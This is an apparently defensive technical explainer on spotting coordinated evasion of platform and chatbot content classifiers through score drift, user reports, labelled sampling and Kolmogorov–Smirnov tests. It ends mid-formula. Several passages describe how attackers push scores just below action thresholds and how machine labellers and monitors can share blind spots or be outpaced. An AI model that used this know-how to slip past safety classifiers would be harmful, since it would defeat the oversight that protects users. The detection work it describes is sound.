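# Detecting coordinated evasion of content classifiers: score drift, user reports and clustering below the threshold

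## Content classifiers, thresholds and adversaries who adapt

Online platforms and AI services decide what to allow using content classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of content is to break the rules. A classifier on a social network may look for spam, scams or harassment. A classifier around a chatbot may screen both users' requests and the model's answers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's own AI products. Spammers, scammers and other abusers study these filters from the outside. An evasion wave begins when many of them, or one operator with many accounts, change their posts in the same period so that the classifier no longer acts on them. The classifier keeps running and its removals are as accurate as before, so a wave can last for days before anyone at the platform notices. But a wave leaves signs that can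 be measured without people judging individual posts. Scores fall, user reports rise while the classifier's catches do not, and near-identical posts cluster just below the score at which the platform acts.

### From a post to a score to an action

Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have already judged, and it learns patterns in wording, links, images or account behaviour that distinguish posts that break the rules from the rest. It gives each new post a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely to break the rules. A score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of a violation only if the engineers have calibrated the scores against known outcomes. The platform chooses an action threshold and automatically removes, blocks or restricts posts that score at or above it.

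*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the company's defences, which then ran 25 billion checks a day, too many for human reviewers. One of its sample rules applies to messages that contain a link. If a classifier for fakers scores the message above 0.41 and a classifier for bad web addresses scores it above 0.74, the message goes to the recipient's spam folder. Otherwise it goes to the inbox. A message that scores 0.73 on the web-address classifier therefore reaches the inbox, just as one that scores 0.02 would.

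Choosing a threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one. Lowering it catches more abuse but also removes more innocent posts. A Reuters investigation from November 2025, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, used internal documents to show that Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold stay on the platform but pay more for their advertisements. Meta's spokesman replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. On either account, a platform can leave up a lot of content that it suspects is abusive because the content scores below the threshold.

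A violating post is one that breaks the platform's rules, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Some harmful posts are not violating. According to the same investigation, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke company policy. The discussion below concerns only violating posts.

Users of a hypothetical platform publish 1,000,000 posts a day, 10,000 of them violating posts. The platform's action threshold is 0.80. On an ordinary day, 9,000 of the violating posts score 0.80 or more and the platform removes them. The other 1,000 are missed violations, which stay up. Recall, the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, is 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the classifier never removes an innocent post.

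Recall is the measure the platform's operators most want, but they can't read it off a dashboard because someone would first have to find the violations the classifier missed. A computer can immediately count the catch rate, which is the number of posts the classifier acts on per 1,000 posts (here, 9), and the report rate, which is the number of user reports per 1,000 posts.

Outsiders can sometimes measure a catch rate. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the public chat in four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, where hash marks visibly replace filtered words. The filter had altered 88,273 of about 2.04 million messages, or roughly 43 per 1,000. Recall can't be inferred from that figure, so the researchers searched the unfiltered messages separately, with a language model and then by hand, and found that many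 unsafe ones had passed.

Near-duplicates are posts that carry the same message, image or link with small edits. They matter because an operator who wants to reach many people has to post the same lure many times, and identical copies are easy to filter. *TBTrackerX* (Akhtar, Masood and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy account on X (formerly Twitter) that posted pleas for help and similar bait during March 2024 and collected 4,452 replies from 2,647 automated accounts. In one exchange, accounts answered a question about a cryptocurrency wallet with differently worded advice to write to a fake support address. Some replies had similarity scores as high as 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, without being identical.

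### The adversarial cycle

Most machine learning deals with a world that does not mind being learned. A shopper who gets better search results has no reason to mislead the search engine. A spammer does, and Stein and colleagues at Facebook built their account of the problem on that difference. They divide the contest between attacker and defender into four phases, which repeat:

- **Attack.** The campaign is running and the defender has not noticed it. Only the attacker's own resources and site-wide limits on posting speed hold it back.
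- **Detect.** The defender has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a new model or extending a list of bad links.
- **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker has not yet realised it.
- **Mutate.** The attacker has realised it and is looking for a way around.

The attacker controls the Attack and Detect phases, and the defender controls Defense and Mutate. Detect belongs to the attacker because abusive posts keep reaching users even after the defender notices the campaign, until the response is live. The defender tries to shorten Attack and Detect and lengthen Defense and Mutate until the campaign costs more than it earns.

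The defender can shorten the Attack phase with better user feedback and anomaly detection, and the Detect phase with faster tools for building and deploying models. The defender can prolong Defense by hiding the response, so that the attacker takes longer to notice it, and can prolong Mutate by relying on features that are hard for the attacker to change. Stein (2011) remarked in the slides *Protecting the Graph* that web addresses are cheap and "Text is cheaper!" A classifier that scores mainly the text of a post therefore relies on the feature that attackers can change most easily.

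Facebook went through one round of this cycle with phishing, the theft of passwords through deceptive messages. Early phishers sent predictably worded messages from accounts they had taken over, and the company filtered them easily. The phishers then disguised the text and spread it over more channels. Facebook responded with features based on users' spam reports, network addresses and traces of the disguise. The network-address features forced the attackers to route their traffic through large numbers of other people's machines, which raised their costs.

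Stein and colleagues also plot a single phishing attack hour by hour. A small set of accounts first sends messages that link to a fake page. Some recipients enter their passwords, the attacker takes over their accounts, and those accounts send more messages, so the volume is growing exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook's system detects the attack in hour 8 and immediately applies a first response. It then improves that response and returns the stolen accounts to their owners, and the volume falls as the attacker runs out of accounts. This is a single example chosen by the company's own engineers, so it doesn't establish how long attacks usually last, but it shows how quickly an attack can grow before detection when victims' accounts are used to send more messages.

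The Facebook engineers therefore concluded that fast detection and response can matter more than precision (the share of removals that are correct) or recall. They would rather respond immediately with a false-positive rate of 2%, when an attack has reached only 1,000 users, than take a day to lower the rate to 1% while the attack reaches 100,000. They add that training data goes stale as the attack changes, and that perfecting the response to one attack leaves less time for others.

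That comparison favours acting quickly because it assumes a hundredfold spread in a day. Spam from a fixed number of accounts adds damage each day but does not multiply, so the case for accepting extra mistakes is weaker. Mistakes also affect real people. During a spam purge on X in 2026, one user complained of a wrongful spam notice and got the account back about 12 hours after asking for a review. Acting quickly does not require carelessness, since a platform that notices a campaign early can use some of the time it gains to check for mistakes.

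### Drift that depends on the defender

Engineers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the data a classifier receives, which can make the classifier less accurate. Most drift is unintentional. For example, a football final or an election fills a platform with new names and phrases, and a classifier trained before the event may give harmless posts unusual scores for a week. The usual fix is to retrain the classifier on newer data.

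Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, set adversarial drift apart from this by three marks:

- Only the malicious class changes. Ordinary users go on posting as they did, while the abusers' posts move.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier. Abusers learn what it lets through and move there, and a different classifier would have sent them somewhere else.
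- The change aims to defeat that classifier. It counts as adversarial drift only if the classifier's performance drops.

The dependence on the deployed classifier is the most useful of these to a defender. Abusers can learn from a filter without inside knowledge, because anyone who can post can see which posts survive. But altered posts that get through must score below the action threshold, whatever else has changed about them, so the platform has some idea where to look. There is no similar reason to expect ordinary drift to stop at a threshold the platform chose.

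None of the three marks is directly visible, though. To see that only malicious posts have changed, the platform would need to know which posts are malicious, and the classifier can no longer identify them. The drop in performance is hidden for the same reason. Real campaigns also don't fit the definition neatly, because ordinary users joke about a spreading scam and warn one another, so their posts change too. The marks are best read as a description of what an alarm has to establish, mostly from indirect evidence.

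Sethi and Kantardzic tested their ideas on simulated attacks. Kaushik and Hasan offer evidence that real users adapt to filters. They followed 94 Roblox players, reading 12,612 messages, and found that the players kept changing their wording and refining their methods in what the researchers call a "sustained adversarial cycle". They chose players whom the filter had already caught, so the result does not show how common such behaviour is. The players were also not necessarily working together, whereas an evasion wave is coordinated and usually involves money.

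In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, spent 24 hours posting updates on a campaign against spam, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies automatically, most of them trying to build an audience and sell paid promotion. Bier also described a separate spammer, recognisable by a stock phrase praising a "great trader", who had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. Bier said X's turnaround was now 12 to 18 hours, whereas the same problem would once have lasted for months.

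Forty changes in six months is an average of one every four and a half days. If X had needed 12 to 18 hours to respond each time, the spammer would have gone unblocked for roughly an eighth of the period. That is a good result by the standard of the Facebook cycle, but the spammer still came back. The figures are the company's own, and Bier did not say from what point X measured its response time, how much spam got through in each round, or how many of the blocked methods were attempts to get past a content classifier.

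By contrast, in a case on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, the posts are public but the company's side is missing. Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* reported in July 2026 that accounts had been replying to popular posts for over a year with near-identical screenshots of a fake news story, and that new variants kept appearing. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, tied the posts to a network of more than 10,000 scam websites and believes their odd form serves partly to evade Meta's detection. Meta did not comment before publication, so this remains a well-informed outsider's inference. In its threat report the following month, Meta wrote of its enforcement in general that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," and ranked financially motivated actors among the most adaptable it faces.

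### A wave on the invented platform

Suppose a scam operation has been posting 2,000 of the invented platform's 10,000 daily violating posts. Its posts used to score about 0.95, and the platform removed all of them. The operators rewrite the posts, and the new versions score about 0.70. The scam and the number of posts haven't changed, but every post is now about 0.10 below the threshold and stays up.

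| Per day | Before the wave | During the wave | Can the platform count it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Violating posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Posts the classifier acts on | 9,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Missed violations | 1,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | No |
| Catch rate per 1,000 posts | 9 | 7 | Yes |

Missed violations have tripled, but the only figure in the table that the platform can see changing is the catch rate (the count of removals gives the same information). The catch rate would also be 7 if recall had stayed at 90% and abuse had fallen from 10,000 posts a day to about 7,780, so a manager looking at the dashboard could reasonably take the change for good news. Other common measures would not correct this impression, because the classifier is still right about every post it removes and still runs at its normal speed.

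In a real attack, operators would probably switch over in stages and post more once they found that their posts survived. Even at the example's constant volume, each day that the wave goes unnoticed leaves 2,000 more scam posts in front of users, so over a week the platform misses 21,000 violating posts instead of 7,000.

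## Why human-labelled samples warn too late

The most direct way to find out whether recall has fallen is to have reviewers take a random sample of posts that are still live, judge each one against the rules, and count the violations the classifier missed. A platform that does this for long enough gets a sound estimate of recall.

Labelling samples by hand is a slow way to detect evasion, for several reasons. Reviewers need days or weeks to label a sample. Violations are so rare among live posts that a sample of ordinary size contains hardly any, so analysts average over weeks to get a stable figure. Many of the labels a platform already has are for posts the classifier flagged, so they can't reveal violations it missed. Language models now label posts much faster than people do, which shortens some of these delays but not others.

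### Labels from posts the classifier flagged

Suppose reviewers on the invented platform check 500 removed posts every day. All 500 break the rules before the wave, and all 500 still do during it, because the scam posts that now score 0.70 aren't removed and so aren't checked. The reviewers' labels measure precision, which hasn't changed.

EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, therefore distinguish precision from recall. Measuring precision requires only a sample of what the platform removed, while measuring recall also requires a search of what it left up. To show how a single accuracy figure can mislead, the researchers built a simple keyword filter for about 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified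 nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation log. They judged 1,000 posts that the network's moderation service had labelled as harmful in 2025 and another 1,000 drawn at random. They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the labelled posts. In the random set they found 27 harmful posts, of which the service had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. With so few posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%, but even at 41% the service would still have missed more than half of the harmful posts. All six that it labelled were in categories that Bluesky labels mostly by machine, and it missed all 17 in categories that depend more on people, such as rudeness and threats. The researchers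 note that moderators usually review only what users report or a system brings up.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish this problem from late labelling. An estimate based on late labels is correct about the past and will catch up if the choice of posts to label doesn't depend on the classifier, but it can stay wrong indefinitely if the classifier's decisions determine which posts get labels. For posts still awaiting labels, they propose temporarily using the classifier's own probabilities, recalibrated on the labels that have arrived. They also show that any calibration error carries over into the estimate. An evasion wave causes such an error, because scams that used to score 0.95 now score 0.70, so this method will understate the damage until reviewers have labelled enough of the new posts.

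### What 500 labels a day can show

A random sample of live posts avoids the selection problem. On an ordinary day, 991,000 posts stay live and 1,000 of them are missed violations. If the invented platform labels 500 live posts a day, the sample will contain an average of 500 × 1,000 ÷ 991,000, or about 0.5, missed violations. During the wave, 3,000 of 993,000 live posts are missed violations, so the average rises to 500 × 3,000 ÷ 993,000, or about 1.5. The expected daily count therefore rises by only about one post when missed violations triple.

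Counts this small vary a lot by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, a sample contains no missed violations on 60% of ordinary days and 22% of days in the wave. An alarm set at three or more missed violations goes off on 1.5% of ordinary days and has a 19% chance of detecting the wave on any one day. An alarm set at two or more raises that chance to 45%, but it also goes off on 9% of ordinary days, nearly three times a month.

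Pooling a week of samples helps. Among 3,500 posts, the expected count is 3.5 in an ordinary week and 10.6 in a week of the wave. An alarm at nine or more has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a 73% chance of detecting the wave. Running the daily rule seven times would catch the wave at least once in 78% of weeks, but it would also raise a false alarm in 10% of ordinary weeks. But the pooled count rises slowly. On the third day of the wave, a rolling seven-day sample still includes four ordinary days, so its expected count is only 6.5.

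Labelling adds a further delay. If reviewers take a week to return labels, the team doesn't have them for the first full week of the wave until day 14. By then the operators have got 28,000 scam posts past the classifier, and there is still a more than one in four chance that the count in the labelled sample stays below the alarm level.

A one-week delay is a realistic assumption. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found that the median time from posting to labelling was 8.4 days for rude posts, 10.8 for threats and 13.0 for posts that discriminate against protected groups. These figures include the time before anyone reported the post, so the review itself was faster. Delays are much longer in fraud detection, where it typically takes 30 to 180 days after the decision to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk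 Decision Systems* (2026).

Prati and de Faria give a formula for the simplest failure, in which a window of labelled posts contains no violations. If a share *p* of posts are violations, a window of *W* posts contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^*W*. For the invented platform on ordinary days, getting that probability below 5% takes about 2,970 posts, or six days of sampling. A fixed labelling delay adds its full length to the window, so with a week's delay the team needs 13 days. Even then, the team has only a good chance of seeing at least one violation, and one violation is far too few to show that the rate has changed.

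The formula also assumes that violations arrive independently. Prati and de Faria simulated two rare classes that each made up about 8% of a stream but came in bursts. A window of 60 items contained no member of a given class 57.6% of the time, whereas the formula gives less than 1%. Spam campaigns also come in bursts, so a team that samples from one hour of the day or one part of the site should expect more samples with no violations than the formula predicts.

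Estimating the rate is harder than noticing a jump in it. Wei and colleagues calculate that reviewers must label about 96,000 random posts to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 20% of its true value, at 95% confidence. The number of labels is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the labels needed. At 500 labels a day, the invented platform would need more than six months to label 96,000 posts.

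A platform can reduce the labelling it needs by sampling unevenly. Wei and colleagues sort posts into groups by a classifier's score, label some from each group, and combine the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. On six Reddit communities, this cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because a person still decides every label.

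### Counting views instead of posts

A few large platforms publish prevalence, the share of all content views that went to violating posts. Wei and colleagues knew of only Facebook, YouTube and Snap doing so. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), staff estimate the figure for Facebook and Instagram by sampling views and labelling the post shown in each as violating or not. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of posts that violated the nudity rules. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, for instance in Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties.

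The case for counting views is that a post harms people only when they see it. Facebook's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares the measure to testing the concentration of a pollutant in the air, and notes that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Counting views makes prevalence a good measure of harm but a somewhat worse early warning, because a wave of new posts with few views each hardly affects it, even if some of those posts will spread widely the next day.

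Samples can also miss growth in rare violations. When a sample contains too few violations to support an estimate, Meta reports only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 in 10,000 views". Views of that kind of violation could triple from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without crossing the limit. Meta warns that the limit can also move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in how common the violation is.

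### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has gone furthest in public towards making prevalence fast. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run daily for over a year. Every item that users saw on a given day gets a sampling weight:

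weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε lets items with scores near zero enter the sample. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The chance *p* of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

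A language model then labels each sampled item, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. To undo the uneven sampling, the estimator divides each item's contribution by its chance of being drawn:

prevalence = Σ(views × label ÷ *p*) ÷ Σ(views ÷ *p*)

If two posts have equal views but one scores 0.70 and the other 0.10, the first is seven times as likely to enter the sample, but counts for a seventh as much each time it does. Over many samples the two carry equal weight, so the estimate reflects what users saw rather than how the classifier scored it. Favouring high-scoring posts puts more violations in the sample. In three policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many as it would have by sampling in proportion to views alone.

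Dobi and colleagues report that human review takes days to weeks, with measurements made monthly or quarterly. The language model returns labels in under 24 hours, so Pinterest can measure daily, at about 100 times the volume and about 5% of the cost per label. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Pinterest, gives the labelling time as 10 to 24 hours.

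Pinterest sets its alarms by the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that a test will usually pick up. Its test compares two seven-day averages, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If daily errors are independent, the smallest detectable relative change is about 0.76 × *h* ÷ prevalence, where *h* is half the width of the daily 95% confidence interval. At Pinterest this change is typically 5% to 6.5%, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day depending on the policy area. Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best case. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be correlated, and in many policy areas changing topics and inconsistent labelling move the daily figure more than sampling does, which a larger sample does not fix.

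If every live post on the invented platform gets the same number of views, prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of 200%. By the same formula, the minimum detectable change with 500 plain random labels a day is about 210%, so this increase would be slightly too small to detect, though the formula is rough for such small counts. With 10,000 labels a day, the minimum is 47%. The tripling raises the seven-day average by about 29% after one day and 57% after two, so the alarm would probably go off once the second day's labels came back.

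### When the attacker lowers the score

Pinterest uses classifier scores to choose its sample, and the scores of posts in an evasion wave have dropped. Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of worse scores on a set of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each, then repeated this with scores that separated violations from innocent items less well. The average estimate of the violation rate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. But violations fell from 1.9% of the sample to 1.2% under moderate drift and 0.8% under severe drift, and the confidence interval widened by 27% and 63% respectively.

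That is a mild penalty. In the same simulated population, sampling by views alone gave an interval about 85% wider than sampling with good scores, so the degraded scores were still better than none. However, the simulated drift was milder than a determined attack could cause. In the severe case, violations still scored 0.50 on average, against 0.29 for innocent items, and an attacker can aim for scores below 0.50.

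On the invented platform, suppose live posts score 0.05 on average and the team draws 10,000 a day with Pinterest's weights. If the wave's 2,000 posts scored 0.70, they would supply about 280 of the 10,000. At 0.10 they would supply about 40, and at 0.01 only 4. A plain random sample would contain about 20 whatever the wave's score. The weighted estimate is still unbiased at 0.01, meaning correct on average over many samples, but on any one morning it would depend on a handful of posts, each with a very large weight. This way of sampling is therefore better at finding waves just below the action threshold than waves far below it. A team can reduce this weakness by drawing part of its sample without regard to score.

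Pinterest has an even faster measure, but it would be a poor alarm for evasion. Xu and colleagues sort views into bands by classifier score and multiply each band's share of views by the proportion of target content that the language model found there at the last calibration. The calculation takes under ten seconds and works well for comparing versions of the product, which is its purpose. But it is reliable only if posts with a given score are as likely to be target content as they were at that calibration. If scammers moved their posts into the lowest band, the measure would still use that band's old proportion until the next calibration.

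### How far machine labelling changes the answer

With 10,000 accurate labels a day, the invented platform would hardly need another alarm for a wave of this size, because the expected count of missed violations in the sample would rise from 10 to 30 in a single day. This result depends heavily on the labeller's false positives, though, because innocent posts outnumber missed violations by about a thousand to one. The table assumes plain random sampling and alarms set to go off on about 1% of ordinary days.

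| Labeller | Posts flagged, ordinary day | Posts flagged, day in the wave | Alarm at | Chance of noticing in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10 | 30 | 19 | 99% |
| Finds 90% of violations, wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts | 19 | 37 | 30 | 90% |
| Finds 90% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts | 109 | 127 | 134 | 28% |

Dobi and colleagues make the same point about the level of prevalence. If the true figure is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts, about half of everything it flags is innocent. They can correct for this by calculating true prevalence as (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*), where *f* is the false-positive rate and *r* is the share of violations the labeller finds. This corrects the level but doesn't remove the random noise that false positives add, and it needs a current value of *f*, which comes from human labels.

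Published error rates vary widely. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a test in which Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled 1.25 million news comments for toxicity. Measured against human labels, it found 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. At those rates, the wave would add about 9 posts to a daily count of nearly 1,900, which varies by about 39 from chance alone. These error rates are probably near the high end, since people often disagree about what is toxic.

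Pinterest tunes the instructions it gives models to avoid false positives. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) compared several models with a single non-expert reviewer on adult content. GPT-5, with instructions tuned for few false positives, had a false-positive rate 0.5 percentage points below the reviewer's, but its recall (the share of violations it found) was 10.3 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with more balanced instructions, had recall 22.5 points higher than the reviewer's and a false-positive rate 47.7 points higher. Later models did better in the tests by Dobi and colleagues. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model runs had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below a single reviewer's and recall 5 points lower. These test sets contain about as many violations as innocent items, or deliberately include difficult cases,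 so the results do not give the error rate on ordinary posts. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures confidential, so an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies to Pinterest.

False positives also slow the response. They inflate measured prevalence, so Pinterest checks a sudden rise before accepting that it is real. The model labels the same items again, and experts review the most influential ones. These checks are sensible, but they bring back human review when speed matters most.

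A more serious worry is that the same evasion might get past both the classifier and the labeller. Suppose the labeller in the middle row of the table still finds 90% of ordinary violations but recognises only 20% of the rewritten scams. On a day in the wave, the expected count drops from 37 to 23 and the chance of an alarm drops from 90% to about 9%. The estimator cannot correct for labelling errors, because its guarantee covers only how the posts were chosen.

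Indirect evidence suggests that automated judges share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and more expensive versions did not remove it. Neither paper tested a content classifier and a language model against spammers trying to get past one of them. A language model that reads a whole message may well recognise a scam whose odd spelling confused an older classifier. The risk of shared blind spots is greatest where the classifier is itself a language model or was trained on a language model's labels.

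Tian and colleagues describe Pinterest's safeguard. Experts regularly label new content, including items unlike those already in the test set, and the team checks whether the model performs worse on them. A drop in performance would show that the model is failing on new kinds of abuse. But experts must first label examples of the new evasion, so the check can detect it only as fast as people can review content.

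Some waves are also too small or too fast for labelled samples to catch in time. If the scam operation posted 200 times a day instead of 2,000, the expected count in 10,000 error-free labels would rise only from 10 to 12, and the alarm would go off on 4% of days. Similarly, when an experiment reduced one category of content by about 4%, Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the change from chance with a single measurement by the language model. Facebook detected its fast-growing phishing attack in hour 8, before a labelling run of 10 to 24 hours would have finished.

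Labels can therefore warn early on some platforms. A platform that labels tens of thousands of posts a day by machine and keeps false positives near 0.1% could expect a warning within a day or two if a wave is large enough to triple its missed violations. A few hundred human labels a day, which is all many smaller services have, are too few for an early warning. Signals that need no labels still warn hours earlier than machine labelling, and they matter more when the wave is small or the labeller fails on the same posts as the classifier.

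Labels also provide information that the faster signals cannot. When the catch rate falls, only labels on live posts can show whether abuse has declined or the classifier is missing more of it. Engineers need labelled examples of the new posts to retrain the classifier, and reviewers can supply them far more quickly from a suspicious cluster than from a random sample. Random samples, however, reveal harm that users do not report, which is one reason prevalence and confirmed user reports are only weakly correlated at Pinterest. Even the invented platform's 500 daily labels are worth keeping, because in a little over six months they would let the team estimate the ordinary rate of missed violations to within about 20% and judge how much its faster signals had overlooked.

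## Testing for a fall in classifier scores

The classifier scores each post within moments of its arrival, so a change in the scores can warn of a wave before anyone has labelled a post. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists early-warning signals for risk models whose true outcomes arrive late, and gives a delay of minutes to hours for this signal. The platform compares recent scores with those from an earlier period, the reference window, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than ordinary traffic would explain. Whether it detects a wave depends largely on which posts it compares. The invented platform's 2,000 rewritten scam posts barely change the scores across a million posts, but they stand out when the platform compares only posts from sources it already distrusts.

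### Records to keep

The platform needs to log the score of every post, including the posts it leaves up. If it logged only the scores that led to removals, the 2,000 scam posts would vanish from the log when the wave began, and the other 7,000 entries a day would look the same as before. A platform short of storage can keep all the higher scores and a random sample of the lower ones, as long as it also records the sampling rate.

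Alongside each score, the log needs:

- the model version, because a new version can shift every score on the platform overnight;
- the action threshold in force, because engineers sometimes move it, and removals then change for reasons that have nothing to do with the posts;
- the surface (the part of the product, such as comments or private messages) and the language, because harmless posts score differently in each;
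- the source, meaning the account, any links and a fingerprint of any image or video.

The source field lets analysts pick out posts from known-bad sources, which are accounts, links and media already tied to removed content. The platform should score these posts even when another rule blocks them automatically, because an unusually low score still shows that someone has found wording the classifier misjudges.

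Rounding scores before storing them can distort comparisons between periods, because classifiers give many harmless inputs nearly the same score, close to zero, and rounding makes those scores identical. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested score monitors on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models. An earlier version of Leong's code mishandled identical scores and exaggerated the difference between periods. Fixing it changed the time of the alarm in 92 of 800 test runs, though the overall detection rate barely changed.

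### The reference window

A good reference window covers several whole weeks, so that it includes weekends and every hour of the day, and uses one model version throughout. It should also be free of attacks, although nobody can guarantee this because a wave may have gone unnoticed. Labelled samples arrive too late to warn of a current wave, but those from last month are already available, so the team can use them to choose weeks in which missed violations stayed at their usual level.

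More reference data makes the test more sensitive. In one of Leong's experiments, harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of a stream. A monitor that used the stream's first 100 scores as its reference detected 4 of 10 such attacks. With 500 scores, it detected all 10, because the larger reference was less affected by chance and allowed a lower alarm level.

The team should then freeze the reference, as Leong did, because updating it with recent posts can hide a change. A tutorial for a widely used tool, Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*, shows how. Its detector adds each new batch to its reference data. When the data changed, the detector raised an alarm on the first changed batch but not on the next, because the reference data now included the first.

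A patient attacker could exploit a reference made of the previous seven days' posts. Suppose a wave builds up evenly over 28 days until it has shifted 20% of the posts in some group. Comparing posts with a frozen reference eventually reveals the whole 20%. The seven-day reference is on average only four days old, so it never differs from today's posts by more than 20% × 4 ÷ 28, or about 3%.

However, a frozen reference goes out of date as users change and new features arrive, and the monitor eventually raises alarms about harmless new behaviour. For this reason, Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reference frozen until people decide to replace it, and to replace it only with data from weeks that have since been cleared using labelled samples. This updates the reference without ever including the past few days.

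A new model version makes the old reference scores unusable. The team can rescore the stored reference posts with the new model, but if engineers trained it on some of those posts, it will score them more confidently than fresh ones. Fresh violations would then seem to have lost points even if they had not changed. It is safer to rescore only posts that were not in the training data, or to keep scoring a small sample of traffic with the old model until the new one has produced a few weeks of scores to use as a reference.

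### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose known-bad sources on the invented platform publish 10,000 posts a day, including 2,000 from the scam operation. The operators have opened new accounts but still use links the platform knows. When they rewrite their posts, the scores of those 2,000 posts fall from 0.95 to 0.70, and the other 8,000 scores don't change.

| Score | Reference window | During the wave | Reference, running total | Wave, running total |
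|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.80 and above | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS distance, is the largest gap between the two running totals:

*D* = max |*F*<sub>now</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of posts that score *x* or less, and the maximum is over all values of *x*. In the table the gap is largest at 0.80, where it is 60% − 40%, so *D* = 0.20. The distance increases with any kind of change in the scores, whether they fall, rise or spread out. An evasion wave lowers scores, so the sign of the gap is worth recording as well as its size.

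If the reference sample is much larger than the current sample of *n* posts, chance produces a distance above 1.63 ÷ √*n* about 1% of the time. For 300 posts that level is 0.094, less than half of the wave's distance of 0.20. Known-bad sources supply 300 posts in about 43 minutes, so in principle the test could detect the wave within an hour.

In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the formula assumes that posts are independent. A single operator's posts arrive in bursts of near-duplicates, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 unrelated posts. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) addressed a similar problem in hospital data by replacing the standard formula with 1,000 random reshufflings of the scores. A platform could do the same but shuffle whole accounts instead of single posts, which keeps each burst together.

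Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which they developed a habit of applying to credit scores. It compares the share of posts in each score band:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* ÷ *q*)

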